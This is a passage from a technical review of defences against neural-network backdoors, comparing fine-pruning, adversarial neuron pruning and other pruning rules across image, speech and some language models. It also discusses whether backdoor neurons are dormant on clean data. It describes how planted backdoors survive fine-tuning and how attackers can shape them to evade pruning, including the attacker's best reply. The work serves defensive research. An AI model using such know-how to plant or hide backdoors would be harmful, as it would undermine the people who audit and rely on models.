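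Other researchers got the opposite result on similar problems. According to Liu and colleagues, limited retraining on held-out data was ineffective in the 2017 paper that introduced the sunglasses attack. *Neural Cleanse* planted an ordinary backdoor, triggered by a small white square, in a network trained to recognise 1,283 people from the YouTube Face dataset. One epoch of fine-tuning on a tenth of the training data, with no triggered images, lowered the attack success rate only from 97.2% to 95.1%. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned until convergence, which may explain much of the difference, but the triggers and other training settings differed too.

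*Neural Cleanse* reports that the top 1% of backdoor neurons in the second-to-last layer of its face network had an average activation of 137 on clean images and 1,172 on triggered ones. The backdoor survived fine-tuning even though these neurons were clearly active on clean data. In the other face network, fine-tuning removed the backdoor even though its neurons were dormant. Dormancy is therefore a poor predictor of survival in these two cases. This doesn't refute the dormancy explanation, because the two papers' experiments involved different layers and different lengths of fine-tuning.

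In the speech experiment, fine-tuning left an attack success rate of 43.5% for the ordinary backdoor and 52% for the shared-neuron one, although the shared-neuron backdoor was predicted to have the lower rate. If Liu and colleagues tested triggered copies of all 1,684 test recordings, the choice of recordings is unlikely to explain the 8.5-point gap. But the table gives only one figure per case and no measure of variation, so a different training run might have changed the gap or reversed it. Sharing neurons with the normal task does not appear to have made this backdoor noticeably easier to erase.

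A gap in the argument may help explain this. Clean inputs give a shared neuron some gradient, but that gradient only reduces mistakes on clean inputs. The speech network with the shared-neuron backdoor already classified 98.8% of clean recordings correctly, so fine-tuning had little left to correct, and nothing in training penalised the network's response to the noise pattern. If that response depended on a shared neuron firing unusually strongly, fine-tuning could adjust the neuron's behaviour at normal strengths and leave the strong response mostly intact.

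Adding the pruning step also made a surprising difference on speech, where the backdoor's success rate was 52% after fine-tuning alone and 0% after fine-pruning. Pruning is supposed to remove only decoys from a network with a shared-neuron backdoor, so fine-pruning should do about as well as fine-tuning alone. Liu and colleagues write that the two work equally well against the pruning-aware attack, which is true for faces and roughly true for traffic signs. In the speech network, perhaps pruning also removed some shared neurons, or perhaps the decoys were not as irrelevant as the account assumes. Either way, something other than the stated mechanism contributed to fine-pruning's success in this network.

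On traffic signs, the results went in the predicted direction by a wide margin. After fine-tuning, the ordinary backdoor still had a 92.1% attack success rate, compared with 41.9% for the shared-neuron backdoor. The shared-neuron backdoor was slightly weaker to begin with, but its success rate also fell by 48 points, compared with 7 for the ordinary one.

However, fine-tuning also raised clean accuracy by 5.2 points in the network with the shared-neuron backdoor and by only 0.8 points in the other. The first network evidently had more left to learn about ordinary signs. More mistakes on clean data generally mean larger gradients throughout a network, so fine-tuning may have changed the first network's weights more for that reason alone. The experiment can't separate the effect of sharing neurons from the effect of starting with a less well-trained network.

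### The attacker's best reply

Liu and colleagues also treat the choice of defence as a game. The defender's utility is clean accuracy minus attack success rate, and the attacker's utility is the negative of that. They publish the matrix of utilities for speech. The table adds the values for the other two tasks, calculated the same way from their results.

| Task | Defence | Ordinary backdoor | Shared-neuron backdoor |
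|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Fine-tuning | 0.978 | 0.978 |
| Faces | Fine-pruning | 0.978 | 0.977 |
| Speech | Fine-tuning | 0.555 | 0.468 |
| Speech | Fine-pruning | 0.968 | 0.986 |
| Traffic signs | Fine-tuning | −0.064 | 0.453 |
| Traffic signs | Fine-pruning | 0.585 | 0.508 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that fine-pruning is a better defence than fine-tuning for speech and traffic sign recognition, whichever backdoor the attacker chooses. For face recognition, the two defences are practically tied.

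The fine-pruning paper argues that an attacker who expects fine-tuning should plant an ordinary backdoor, because fine-tuning won't update its dormant neurons. This is correct for traffic signs, where the ordinary backdoor leaves the defender with negative utility, but the paper's own matrix contradicts it for speech. There, the defender's utility is 0.468 with the shared-neuron backdoor and 0.555 with the ordinary one, so the attacker should prefer shared neurons. Against fine-pruning, the reverse is true, and the attacker does better with the ordinary backdoor on speech and the shared-neuron backdoor on traffic signs. If dormancy decided whether fine-tuning worked, we would expect the attacker's best reply to fine-tuning to be the same across tasks.

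The utility is a crude measure because it weights a point of clean accuracy and a point of attack success equally, which few owners of a traffic-sign detector would accept. The traffic-sign values also use the looser definition of attack success, so they aren't comparable with the values for faces and speech.

### How far three networks can take the argument

The experiments show that backdoors can sit largely in neurons that are quiet on clean data, that attackers can move them into neurons that clean data also activates, and that fine-tuning can succeed or fail against either kind. Three networks are too few to tell how often any of this happens. The tasks also differ in dataset, architecture, trigger, type of attack and poisoning rate, so any of these differences could explain why the face backdoor vanished and the traffic-sign backdoor survived.

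The comparison between ordinary and shared-neuron backdoors is closer to a controlled experiment, since the task and architecture stay the same. But besides changing the overlap between clean and backdoor neurons, the pruning-aware attack confines the normal task to a fraction of the layer and changes the network's training history. Fine-tuning might affect such a network differently even if it had no backdoor.

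More important for the gradient explanation, Liu and colleagues inferred that fine-tuning leaves the weights of dormant backdoor neurons unchanged, but did not report measuring them. Comparing those weights before and after fine-tuning would have tested this directly. They could also have restored the original weights of the last convolutional layer in the fine-tuned face network. The backdoor's return would have shown that changes in that layer had disabled it; otherwise, changes elsewhere were enough to keep it disabled. Because they looked only at the last convolutional layer, they couldn't say whether the backdoor also depended on neurons in other layers that were active on clean inputs and that fine-tuning could therefore change.

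The researchers tested only convolutional networks with ReLU activations, and they were not sure the defence would work on other architectures, such as the recurrent networks then common for language. Outside image models, the evidence that backdoors are localised has since been mixed. In language models, *ToxScreen* (2026) found that some kinds of pruning weakened one backdoor faster than they weakened general ability, but that another backdoor was at least as widely distributed as general ability.

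Their other caveat is that fine-tuning is ordinary training from a starting point the attacker has chosen. If there is a local minimum of the clean loss close to that point, and the backdoor still works there, fine-tuning may settle in it. Liu and colleagues could not rule out that an attacker could find such a starting point, even against fine-pruning.

The dormant-neuron explanation is a special case of this worry. Small changes to a silent neuron's weights don't change the loss on clean data, but the loss can also stay the same, or nearly the same, when several active neurons change together in ways that cancel out on clean inputs. A backdoor that depends on such a combination could survive fine-tuning without any dormant neurons, and pruning by average activation would miss it.

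## What does adversarial neuron pruning add?

Fine-pruning removes neurons that have low activation on clean data. Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, instead remove neurons that cause many errors when their weights change slightly. This erased several backdoors that survived fine-pruning, without any fine-tuning. Wu and Wang explain the result by assuming that backdoor neurons are dormant. But selecting neurons by sensitivity can easily miss one that is completely inactive on clean data, so the method's success suggests that the backdoors depended on neurons that were still slightly active. Other researchers have had mixed results with the method.

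### Perturbing neurons instead of images

The method starts from a neuron with weights *w* and bias *b* and multiplies each by its own factor close to 1:

output = max(0, (1 + *p*) · (*w* · *x*) + (1 + *q*) · *b*)

*p* and *q* must lie between −*ε* and *ε*, so with *ε* = 0.4 the weights and the bias can each grow or shrink by up to 40%. All the weights of one neuron share the same *p*, so the perturbation changes how strongly the neuron responds to its pattern, but not the pattern itself. The method then searches by gradient for the values of *p* and *q*, across all neurons at once, that maximize the loss on clean images.

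Wu and Wang tried this on three ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. One network had no backdoor, one had a fixed trigger in the style of *BadNets*, and one had a trigger that varied from image to image. For the same *ε*, the backdoored networks always made more errors than the clean one. In most of these errors, they misclassified an image as "plane", the attacker's target class, although none of the images carried a trigger. The clean network did not favor that class.

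The backdoor itself seems to cause the sensitivity. Class sizes were another possible explanation for the preference, because poisoning in the style of *BadNets* relabels images from nine classes as the tenth, which left the target class with 7,250 training images and every other class with 4,750. Wu and Wang therefore trained a network without a backdoor on equally unbalanced data. Its error rate was close to that of the ordinary clean network, and it chose the target class much less often than the backdoored one did. They also tested an attack that leaves the class sizes equal, and the network still assigned most misclassified images to the target class.

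### Learning which neurons to prune

To turn this observation into a defence, Wu and Wang give each neuron a mask *m*, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies its weights. All masks start at 1, and training then adjusts them to minimise

*α* · *L*(*m* · *w*, *b*) + (1 − *α*) · max over *p*, *q* of *L*((*m* + *p*) · *w*, (1 + *q*) · *b*)

where *L* is the loss on clean images. The first term keeps the masks high on neurons that the normal task needs. The second lowers the masks on neurons through which a perturbation can do the most harm. Wu and Wang set *α* to 0.2, so the second term has four times the weight of the first.

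Because *p* is added to *m*, a perturbation can raise a neuron's weights to 1.4 times their original values when its mask is 1, but to only 0.4 times when its mask is 0. Lowering the mask therefore limits how strongly a perturbation can make the neuron respond.

Each training step goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of clean images and random starting values for *p* and *q*.
2. Move each *p* and *q* by *ε* in the direction that raises the loss, then clip them to the allowed range.
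3. Adjust the masks by gradient descent on the objective above, and clip them to between 0 and 1.

After 2,000 steps, the defender prunes every neuron whose mask is below 0.2 by setting its weights to zero. The biases and the weights of all other neurons stay the same. This makes the experiment easier to interpret than fine-pruning, because any fall in the attack success rate must be caused by removing neurons.

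Batch normalization requires a small adjustment. If it follows the weighted sum, multiplying *w* and *b* by the same factor has no effect, because the normalization divides the factor out again. Wu and Wang therefore perturb the learned scale *γ* and shift *β* instead, and move the mask in the same way:

*z* = (*m* + *p*) · *γ* · (*u* − *μ*) / *σ* + (1 + *q*) · *β*

### Six attacks and 500 clean images

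In their main experiment, Wu and Wang planted six backdoors in ResNet-18 and gave each defence 500 clean images, 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set. The table gives clean accuracy followed by attack success rate, averaged over five runs.

| Attack | No defence | Fine-pruning | Adversarial neuron pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets: small checkerboard in a corner | 93.7% / 100% | 92.2% / 5.3% | 90.2% / 0.5% |
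| Blend: faint random pattern over the whole image | 94.8% / 100% | 92.4% / 65.4% | 93.4% / 0.5% |
| Input-aware: trigger varies by image, one target class | 93.9% / 98.5% | 91.6% / 20.7% | 92.6% / 0.9% |
| Input-aware: each class shifts to the next | 94.1% / 92.9% | 92.3% / 32.4% | 92.8% / 0.9% |
| Clean-label: poisoned images keep their correct labels | 93.8% / 99.9% | 91.9% / 3.4% | 92.7% / 4.0% |
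| Sinusoidal: wave pattern over the image | 93.6% / 94.3% | 91.6% / 0.3% | 93.4% / 0.3% |

Adversarial neuron pruning reduced the attack success rate to below 1% in five of the six cases and lowered clean accuracy by an average of 1.5 points. Plain fine-tuning at the higher of two learning rates reduced attack success almost as much, but lowered clean accuracy considerably more.

Much of fine-pruning's 65% attack success rate on Blend reflects the shortage of data, so it is weak evidence against the idea that backdoor neurons are dormant on clean images. With 5,000 clean images, fine-pruning reduced the rate to 0.4%, lower than the 2.1% that adversarial neuron pruning reached, although its clean accuracy was 5.6 points worse. Adversarial neuron pruning can also prune any layer, while fine-pruning prunes only the last convolutional one. The two methods differ in too many ways for their results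 to show whether low activation or high sensitivity identifies backdoor neurons better.

With only 50 clean images, adversarial neuron pruning still kept the attack success rate below 3% for five attacks and at 5.7% for Blend, but clean accuracy fell to between 86% and 90%.

### How many neurons hold the backdoor?

By Wu and Wang's count, ResNet-18 has 4,810 neurons. Their method pruned 233 of them to remove the Blend backdoor, or just under 5%. It is tempting to read this as the size of the backdoor, but their other runs on the same attack show why that would be a mistake:

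| Largest perturbation *ε* | Search steps per mask update | Neurons pruned | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 159 | 65.2% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 188 | 13.4% |
| 0.1 | 5 | 235 | 1.1% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 233 | 0.5% |
| 0.4 | 5 | 281 | 5.3% |
| 0.4 | 10 | 296 | 31.3% |

The run that pruned the most neurons left nearly a third of the attacks working. Wu and Wang attribute this to the combination of a large perturbation and a thorough search, which makes many ordinary neurons look sensitive too, so the method can no longer distinguish them from the backdoor neurons. They also suspect that even their standard setting prunes some sensitive neurons unrelated to the backdoor. Pruning the 233 neurons removed this backdoor, but pruning fewer might have been enough.

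In a later experiment in *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, Li, Lyu and colleagues (2023) ran adversarial neuron pruning on their own Blend backdoor, also in ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. It pruned 42 neurons and reached the same attack success rate of 0.5%, while their own method needed to prune 28. Across twelve attacks, adversarial neuron pruning removed between 42 and 199 neurons, at most about 4% of the network. So the backdoors it erased depended on a small minority of neurons, but the number varies with the trained network and the pruning settings.

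The number of neurons pruned also varies with depth. In a small convolutional network for handwritten digits, Wu and Wang pruned two neurons in the second convolutional layer, and the attack success rate fell from almost 100% to 0.4% while clean accuracy stayed at 99%. When they pruned only the fully connected layer, they removed 150 of its 512 neurons, but the attack success rate was still 4.4% and clean accuracy fell by 7 points. In a separate network with only fully connected layers, they pruned 560 of 2,000 neurons.

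Wu and Wang conjecture that a simple trigger relies mostly on neurons in the early, convolutional layers. If so, a backdoor can depend on only two neurons in one layer and then affect a hundred in the next. It would therefore look concentrated or spread out depending on which layer one examines, and fine-pruning may miss the two neurons because it prunes only one layer.

### Sensitive neurons and dormant neurons

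Wu and Wang explain their results by saying that a backdoor neuron outputs almost nothing on clean images, but that the right perturbation can raise its output until it fires without the trigger. They cite Liu and colleagues' fine-pruning paper for the low output on clean images and report no activations of their own.

The earlier worked example shows when such an explanation can hold. In that example, an image with trigger feature *t* gives the neuron a sum of 4*t* − 2. With *ε* = 0.4, the strongest allowed perturbation raises the weights by 40% and shrinks the bias by 40%, which changes the sum to 5.6*t* − 1.2.

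| Image | Trigger feature *t* | Original output | Output under the strongest perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary clean image | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clean image slightly like the trigger | 0.3 | 0 | 0.48 |
| Clean image more like the trigger | 0.55 | 0.2 | 1.88 |
| Triggered image | 1 | 2 | 4.4 |

The explanation fits the third row well, where a neuron that barely fired now responds to a clean image almost as strongly as it originally did to the trigger. It fails in the first row because the weighted input is zero and a 40% change cannot make a negative bias positive, so the neuron stays off.

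In the second row, a perturbation could turn the neuron on, but the search follows gradients, and those for *p* and *q* are zero while the neuron is off. The search therefore finds such a perturbation only if its random starting values switch the neuron on, which happens in about 7.5% of draws. The mask's gradient is also zero while the neuron is off. If the neuron stays off throughout, its mask remains at 1 and the defender keeps it, for the same reason that a strictly dormant neuron survives fine-tuning.

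Gentle fine-tuning hardly changes a neuron that rarely fires. The perturbation search can still expose such a neuron because it uses only the sign of the gradient, so any nonzero gradient, however small, moves *p* and *q* by the full amount.

One of Wu and Wang's control experiments supports the same conclusion. They learned masks for a BadNets network from the clean loss alone, without perturbations. No mask came close to 0, but when they pruned the neurons with the lowest masks first, the backdoor still collapsed after they had removed a little over 5% of the network, and clean accuracy began to fall. Neurons that were off for every clean image would have kept the highest possible mask and been pruned last, so at least some of the neurons this backdoor needed were probably active on clean images.

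This inference has gaps. A dormant neuron can become active when the masks of earlier neurons are lowered, or when batch normalization uses statistics from clean batches. During the perturbation search, 40% increases in successive layers can also compound and activate a neuron that no change to its own weights could activate. Determining how inactive the pruned neurons were would require a record of their activations.

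### Other ways to choose the neurons

Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, use no images at all. They estimate each channel's Lipschitz constant, which limits how much its output can change for a given change in the input image. Adversarial neuron pruning measures how sensitive the network's output is to a neuron, while this rule measures how sensitive the neuron is to the image. An upper bound comes from multiplying the spectral norm of the channel's own weights, the most they can stretch any input, by the spectral norms of all earlier layers. Channels in the same layer share the second factor, so the defender only has to compare the first. On CIFAR-10, the rule prunes channel *k* if

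*σ*ₖ > mean + 3 × standard deviation

where *σ*ₖ is the spectral norm of that channel's weights and the mean and standard deviation cover its layer. Unlike Wu and Wang's method, this rule can select a neuron that is silent on every clean image. To check it, Zheng and colleagues measured the trigger-activated change of every channel in a BadNets network. Most channels with an extremely large change also had an unusually high bound. In *Pre-Activation Distributions Expose Backdoor Neurons* (2022), Zheng and other researchers propose two more rules, both based on how a neuron's sum is distributed before the activation function.

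Li, Lyu and colleagues first make the network unlearn its normal task by raising the loss on clean images, with every weight free to change, until accuracy is near chance. They then learn one mask per channel to restore as much clean accuracy as possible, and prune the channels with low masks from the original network. They assume that training on clean images, even to raise the loss, mostly leaves the backdoor alone. As evidence, they report that the unlearned network tends to assign clean images to the attacker's class. But Wu and Wang saw the same thing when they raised the clean loss by perturbing neurons, so the unlearning may have amplified the backdoor neurons rather than left them alone.

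Li, Jiang and Yi (2024), in *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, propose a pruning rule based on weight magnitude. They removed channels one at a time and recorded how much the loss rose on clean and on triggered images. Among channels with the same effect on the clean loss, most backdoor channels had larger weights than clean ones, so the method looks for channels whose weights are large relative to that effect. Removing some channels raised both losses, which means that those channels were neurons shared by the clean task and the backdoor.

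The most recent method, *CL-Guard* (2026), works the other way round. Xiao, Huang and colleagues identify the neurons that contribute most to correct predictions on clean images and keep 60% of the network as this critical set. They train the critical neurons with the others switched off, then use a second network to recover clean accuracy. They assume that backdoor neurons contribute little on clean images and so rarely enter the critical set. Choosing the neurons at random gave worse results in an ablation, but this does not show how many backdoor neurons the critical set contained.

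Li, Jiang and Yi compared five of the pruning rules on ten backdoors in ResNet-18. The table gives the attack success rate after each defence for five of the attacks, and the average over all ten. FC, DFST and LIRA are more elaborate attacks than the first two in the table.

| Rule | BadNets | Blend | FC | DFST | LIRA | Average of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low activation (fine-pruning) | 25.3% | 76.4% | 98.0% | 80.8% | 90.5% | 60.2% |
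| Adversarial neuron pruning | 1.1% | 0.9% | 77.4% | 19.8% | 21.3% | 14.3% |
| Channel Lipschitz constant | 1.3% | 1.7% | 65.9% | 58.8% | 60.6% | 21.4% |
| Unlearn and recover | 0.5% | 1.3% | 1.6% | 25.7% | 18.6% | 5.8% |
| Weight magnitude | 0.5% | 0.9% | 1.9% | 20.4% | 9.7% | 4.0% |

The paper reports an average of 7.6% for unlearn-and-recover, but the ten individual figures average 5.8%. The researchers' own method performs best, as is usual in this literature.

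Four of the five rules work about equally well against BadNets and Blend, so they may find the same neurons, but none of these papers reports checking this. Li, Lyu and colleagues count how many neurons their method and adversarial neuron pruning each remove, but not how many both remove. Li, Jiang and Yi argue that adversarial perturbation exposes only the strongest backdoor neurons while unlearning exposes more of them, but they do not compare the two sets.

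Adversarial neuron pruning and the channel Lipschitz rule could reach similar attack success rates without pruning any of the same neurons. If a trigger detector in an early layer acts through a few neurons in a later one, pruning either group disables the backdoor. Comparing which neurons each rule prunes matters for the dormancy question because the rules differ in whether they can find silent neurons. If the channel Lipschitz rule regularly removed backdoor neurons that adversarial neuron pruning kept, the obvious next step would be to measure those neurons' activations.

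### Did the results hold up?

Other teams have mostly confirmed that adversarial neuron pruning works against simple triggers, but they have also found attacks it fails to stop. In Wu and Wang's own six tests, the average attack success rate after pruning was 1.2%. Li, Lyu and colleagues, also using 500 clean images, measured an average of 14.3% over twelve attacks. In their tests, the method did worst against FC, which succeeded 74.8% of the time and also defeated it in the ten-attack comparison. They suggest that FC gives triggered and clean images such similar internal features that perturbation cannot separate the neurons involved.

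Zheng and colleagues found that the attack success rate after pruning averaged 18.2% over seven attacks, or about 7% without the worst one. The worst was a version of BadNets in which the trigger shifts each class to the next, and its success rate was still 86.2%. The lack of a single target class for a perturbation to push images towards may explain part of this result, but not all of it, because Wu and Wang had reduced a different attack with the same labelling scheme to 0.9%.

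Xiao and colleagues report the clearest failure. They gave the method 5,000 clean images, ten times as many as in the other replications, and used the default settings of BackdoorBench, a public benchmark for backdoor attacks and defences. The attack success rate still averaged more than 80% over eleven attacks on CIFAR-10, and 67% on Tiny ImageNet, a larger set of images. For BadNets, pruning lowered clean accuracy from 91.7% to 58.4% but the attack success rate only from 93.5% to 86.2%, so it removed many neurons that the normal task needed and left most of the backdoor. For the TrojanNet attack on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy and attack success rate were the same as with no defence, so the method may have pruned nothing.

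With the same amount of clean data, Wu and Wang reported attack success rates below 4% on all six of their attacks. Xiao and colleagues used a variant of ResNet-18 and a higher poisoning rate for most attacks, and did not investigate the discrepancy. The pruning settings are a plausible cause, because the number of search steps strongly affected the Blend results. The three earlier comparisons all tuned each defence's settings to perform best against the attacks. A real defender cannot do this because they cannot measure the attack success rate. Wu and Wang suggest planting a known backdoor, tuning the method on it, and reusing the settings. They used one configuration for all six of their attacks, but a fixed configuration can also fail badly, as the benchmark's defaults did.

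Under those defaults, fine-pruning left an average attack success rate of 23%, far below that of adversarial neuron pruning. Adversarial neuron pruning left the lower rate in all the earlier comparisons, so the ranking of the two methods is weak evidence about whether backdoor neurons are better described as dormant or as sensitive.

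## Are backdoor neurons really silent and short of gradient?

The dormancy explanation claims that backdoor neurons are silent or nearly silent on clean inputs, and that they therefore get less gradient than other neurons during clean-data fine-tuning. Pruning tests these claims only indirectly, but researchers who plant their own backdoors can measure activations and gradients. Their activation measurements show that the trigger strongly changes some neurons, but they rarely show that those neurons are silent without it. The few gradient measurements count against the claim that backdoor neurons get less gradient, at least in the last layers. They suggest that backdoors survive instead because the network already fits the clean data so well that fine-tuning barely changes any neuron, dormant or not.

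### Trigger-activated change

Zheng and colleagues, who proposed the channel Lipschitz rule, ran each test image through a network twice, with and without the trigger, and measured how much each channel changed. They call the average difference the trigger-activated change:

trigger-activated change = average over images *x* of ‖*F*(*x* with trigger) − *F*(*x*)‖

Here *F*(*x*) is the channel's map for image *x*, and the bars stand for the square root of the sum of squared differences over all positions. Defenders cannot compute this quantity because they don't have the trigger. In a BadNets network, a few channels in some layers scored far higher than the rest, and the researchers took these to be the likely backdoor neurons.

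A large change does not mean that a neuron is dormant. A neuron that goes from 0 to 2 when the trigger appears changes as much as one that goes from 50 to 52. The leading backdoor neurons in the *Neural Cleanse* face network would score very high even though they are clearly active on clean images. The bars also discard the sign, so a neuron that the trigger switches off scores the same as one that it switches on. In the formula as published, *F* is the channel's value before the ReLU, so a rise from −6 to −1 counts as a change of 5 even though the neuron outputs zero both times.

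A large change does not prove that the backdoor needs the neuron, either. In their paper on pre-activation distributions, Zheng et al. measure that by removing one neuron at a time:

sensitivity = *L*(whole network) − *L*(network without the neuron)

*L* is the loss on triggered images with their correct labels, which is high while the backdoor works. A neuron therefore has positive sensitivity if removing it weakens the backdoor. Sensitivity can miss redundant neurons. If ten neurons carry the trigger's signal and any five are enough, removing one changes almost nothing, so each has a sensitivity near zero even though the trigger changes all ten.

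### Different on triggered inputs, but silent on clean ones?

Zheng et al. also recorded each neuron's pre-activation, which they define as the largest value in the channel's map before the ReLU, on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with and without the trigger. For ordinary neurons in a backdoored ResNet-18, the two sets of values nearly coincided. For backdoor neurons they were clearly separate. The researchers model a neuron's values on the poisoned training set as a mixture of two normal distributions:

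(1 − *ρ*) · *N*(*μ*, *σ*²) + *ρ* · *N*(*μ*′, *σ*′²)

*ρ* is the poisoning rate, *μ* the mean on clean images and *μ*′ the mean on triggered ones. In a backdoor neuron, *μ* and *μ*′ are far apart.

Dormancy should be tested on values before the ReLU, because they show how far below zero a silent neuron is. But the model constrains only the gap between the means. A neuron with *μ* = −2 and *μ*′ = 2 may be silent on clean images, while one with *μ* = 1 and *μ*′ = 5 has the same gap and may fire on nearly all of them. The axis in the published plot of a typical backdoor neuron runs from 0 to 1. If the clean values there are positive, that neuron was weakly active somewhere in most clean images. One neuron is not enough to generalise from, and the paper does not report how many backdoor neurons had clean values below zero.

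One of the two pruning rules in the paper uses this gap without needing any triggered images. Batch normalization stores the mean and standard deviation of each neuron's sum during training, when some images carried the trigger. The defender computes the same two numbers on clean images and measures how far apart the two normal distributions are, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

*D* = ln(*σ*_stored ÷ *σ*_clean) + (*σ*_clean² + (*μ*_clean − *μ*_stored)²) ÷ (2*σ*_stored²) − ½

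In the earlier batch-normalization example, the stored mean was 0.4 and the stored standard deviation was 1.2. If the clean values have mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, *D* is about 2.04. For a neuron that the trigger doesn't affect, *D* is close to zero. With 500 clean images, pruning the neurons with unusually high values of *D* brought the attack success rate below 8% for all seven attacks tested on CIFAR-10. This rule can detect a neuron that is silent on clean images, but it detects active backdoor neurons just as well, so its success doesn't show which kind it found.

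Several other papers report the same separation. *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations* (2023) finds that a trigger shifts a layer's activations in a similar direction for different images, and that a network without the backdoor shows almost no such shift. In *UNIT* (2024), the neurons selected as responsible for the backdoor had much higher activations on 1,000 triggered images than on 1,000 clean ones. *PBP* (2024) reports a similar deviation in malware classifiers. All three show that backdoor neurons respond differently to triggered inputs, which is a weaker claim than saying they are dormant.

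*Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to testing whether backdoor neurons are quiet. It compares clean unlearning, which Li, Lyu and colleagues had used and which raises the loss on clean images, with poison unlearning, which raises the loss on triggered images with the attacker's label and so destroys the backdoor. Across four attacks, the neurons whose weights changed most under one method also tended to change most under the other.

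Neurons that changed more during clean unlearning also tended to have higher activations beforehand, and this held to some extent for clean images as well as triggered ones. The highest average activation in the layer was 1.71 in the backdoored network and 0.57 in one without a backdoor. If backdoor neurons were the quietest in the layer, we would expect the opposite pattern on clean images. However, the ranking is based on weight changes during training on clean images, so a completely silent neuron would tend to rank near the bottom even if the backdoor depended on it.

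### Hybrid neurons in speech networks

Zhou, Lin and Liu (2025), in *Gradient Norm-based Fine-Tuning for Backdoor Defense in Automatic Speech Recognition*, look for shared neurons directly by zeroing one neuron's weights at a time and recording how the loss changes on clean and on triggered recordings. Their backdoor loss compares the network's output with the attacker's target label, so a rise means the backdoor has weakened.

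| Type of neuron | Clean loss after removal | Backdoor loss after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Rises | Falls |
| Backdoored | Falls | Rises |
| Hybrid | Rises | Rises |
| Redundant | Doesn't rise | Doesn't rise |

The paper plots the neurons in the last two convolutional layers of a network with a BadNets-style backdoor and finds all four types. Other papers call the hybrid neurons "shared neurons". The plots show that shared neurons exist in an ordinary backdoored network, but the paper gives no counts, so it doesn't establish how common they are.

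The boundaries between the types are set at exactly zero, so a neuron counts as hybrid even if removing it raises both losses by a negligible amount. A strictly dormant backdoor neuron fits none of the four types well. If zeroing its weights leaves it off, the clean loss doesn't change, so the neuron falls on the line between "backdoored" and "hybrid". A neuron strictly inside either region must affect the network's output on some clean recordings. A neuron's distance from that line would therefore be useful evidence of whether it is dormant, but the paper uses only the sign of each change in loss.

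Fine-pruning did badly on these networks. On a ten-word task with a ResNet, it lowered the average attack success rate from 91.7% to 25.0%, but clean accuracy fell from 94.5% to 31.6%. On an LSTM, a recurrent network, clean accuracy fell from 94.8% to 70.9% and the attack still succeeded 79.6% of the time. If the backdoor were in neurons that the normal task didn't need, removing the least active neurons should have reduced clean accuracy much less. Poorly chosen pruning settings could also explain part of the lost accuracy, since fine-tuning afterwards did not restore it.

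### Does low clean activation pick out the right neurons?

Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, argue that existing rules for finding backdoor neurons often agree poorly with trigger-activated change. They include inactivity on clean data among these rules. Their version of the measure keeps the sign, so it distinguishes neurons that the trigger excites from neurons that it suppresses:

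change in neuron *i* = average over *x* of (*f*ᵢ(*x* with trigger) − *f*ᵢ(*x*))

They concentrate on the layer just before the final linear one, where the effects of all earlier layers accumulate. To estimate the changes without the trigger, they look for the smallest vector *s* that, when added to the layer's output, sends every clean image to a chosen class *k*:

minimise ½‖*s*‖² subject to (*w*ₖ − *w*ⱼ) · (*s* + *h*(*x*)) ≥ 0 for every image *x* and every other class *j*

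*h*(*x*) is the layer's output, and *w*ₖ and *w*ⱼ are the final layer's weights for the two classes. The defender solves this once per class. The class with an unusually short *s* is probably the attacker's target. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the *s* for the target class closely resembled the true trigger-activated changes.

This resemblance could mean that the backdoor uses shared neurons. The solution is always a weighted sum of the differences *w*ₖ − *w*ⱼ, so *s* is large for the neurons that the final layer uses to tell the target class from the others. Many of those neurons presumably fire on ordinary pictures of the target class. A backdoor that excites such neurons uses shared neurons, even if they are quiet on pictures of the other nine classes. But training on poisoned data would also give a pure trigger detector a large weight for the target class, so the resemblance would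 appear in that case too. Recording each neuron's activation on clean pictures of the target class would help to tell the two cases apart.

To repair the network, Iwahana's team fine-tunes it to classify clean images correctly even after *s* is added to the layer's output. This trains the network on activations that resemble those of triggered images, which ordinary clean-data fine-tuning does not do.

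### Zhu and colleagues' diagnosis

Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023) test the gradient claim most directly in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*. They planted a Blend backdoor in PreAct-ResNet18 at a 10% poisoning rate, then fine-tuned the network for 100 epochs on 5% of the clean CIFAR-10 training data, or 2,500 images, at the learning rate used for the original training. The attack success rate fell only from 97.7% to 82.2%, while clean accuracy fell from 93.4% to 92.5%.

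To find out why, they examined the fine-tuned network in three ways. A two-dimensional map of its internal features showed the triggered images still clustered together. The weight norms of the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer had hardly changed. They also sorted those neurons by trigger-activated change and plotted the norm of each one's gradient on the first batch of 256 clean images. All the gradients were small, and the neurons most affected by the trigger did not have clearly different gradients from the rest.

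If dormancy protected the backdoor neurons in this layer, their gradients should have been noticeably smaller than those of the other neurons. The researchers instead argue that the network had already learned to classify clean images, so training on more of them gave every neuron only a small gradient.

A low clean loss shrinks the gradients of active and dormant neurons alike, because it shrinks the error factor *δ* in each neuron's gradient formula. This factor is the same for every neuron that feeds a given class score. If the network gives the correct class a probability of 99.9%, no *δ* is larger than 0.001 in size. On a badly misclassified image, the *δ* for the correct class is close to 1 in size.

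Two details limit how far this result counts against dormancy, and the first is the architecture. PreAct-ResNet18 applies batch normalization and the ReLU before each convolution instead of after it, so the last convolution's output is added to a skip connection without passing through its own ReLU. The factor that would zero a silent neuron's gradient is therefore missing. Some versions add a ReLU after the sum, but it blocks the gradient only where the whole sum is negative. A neuron in this layer can therefore have an output near zero on every clean image and still receive gradient.

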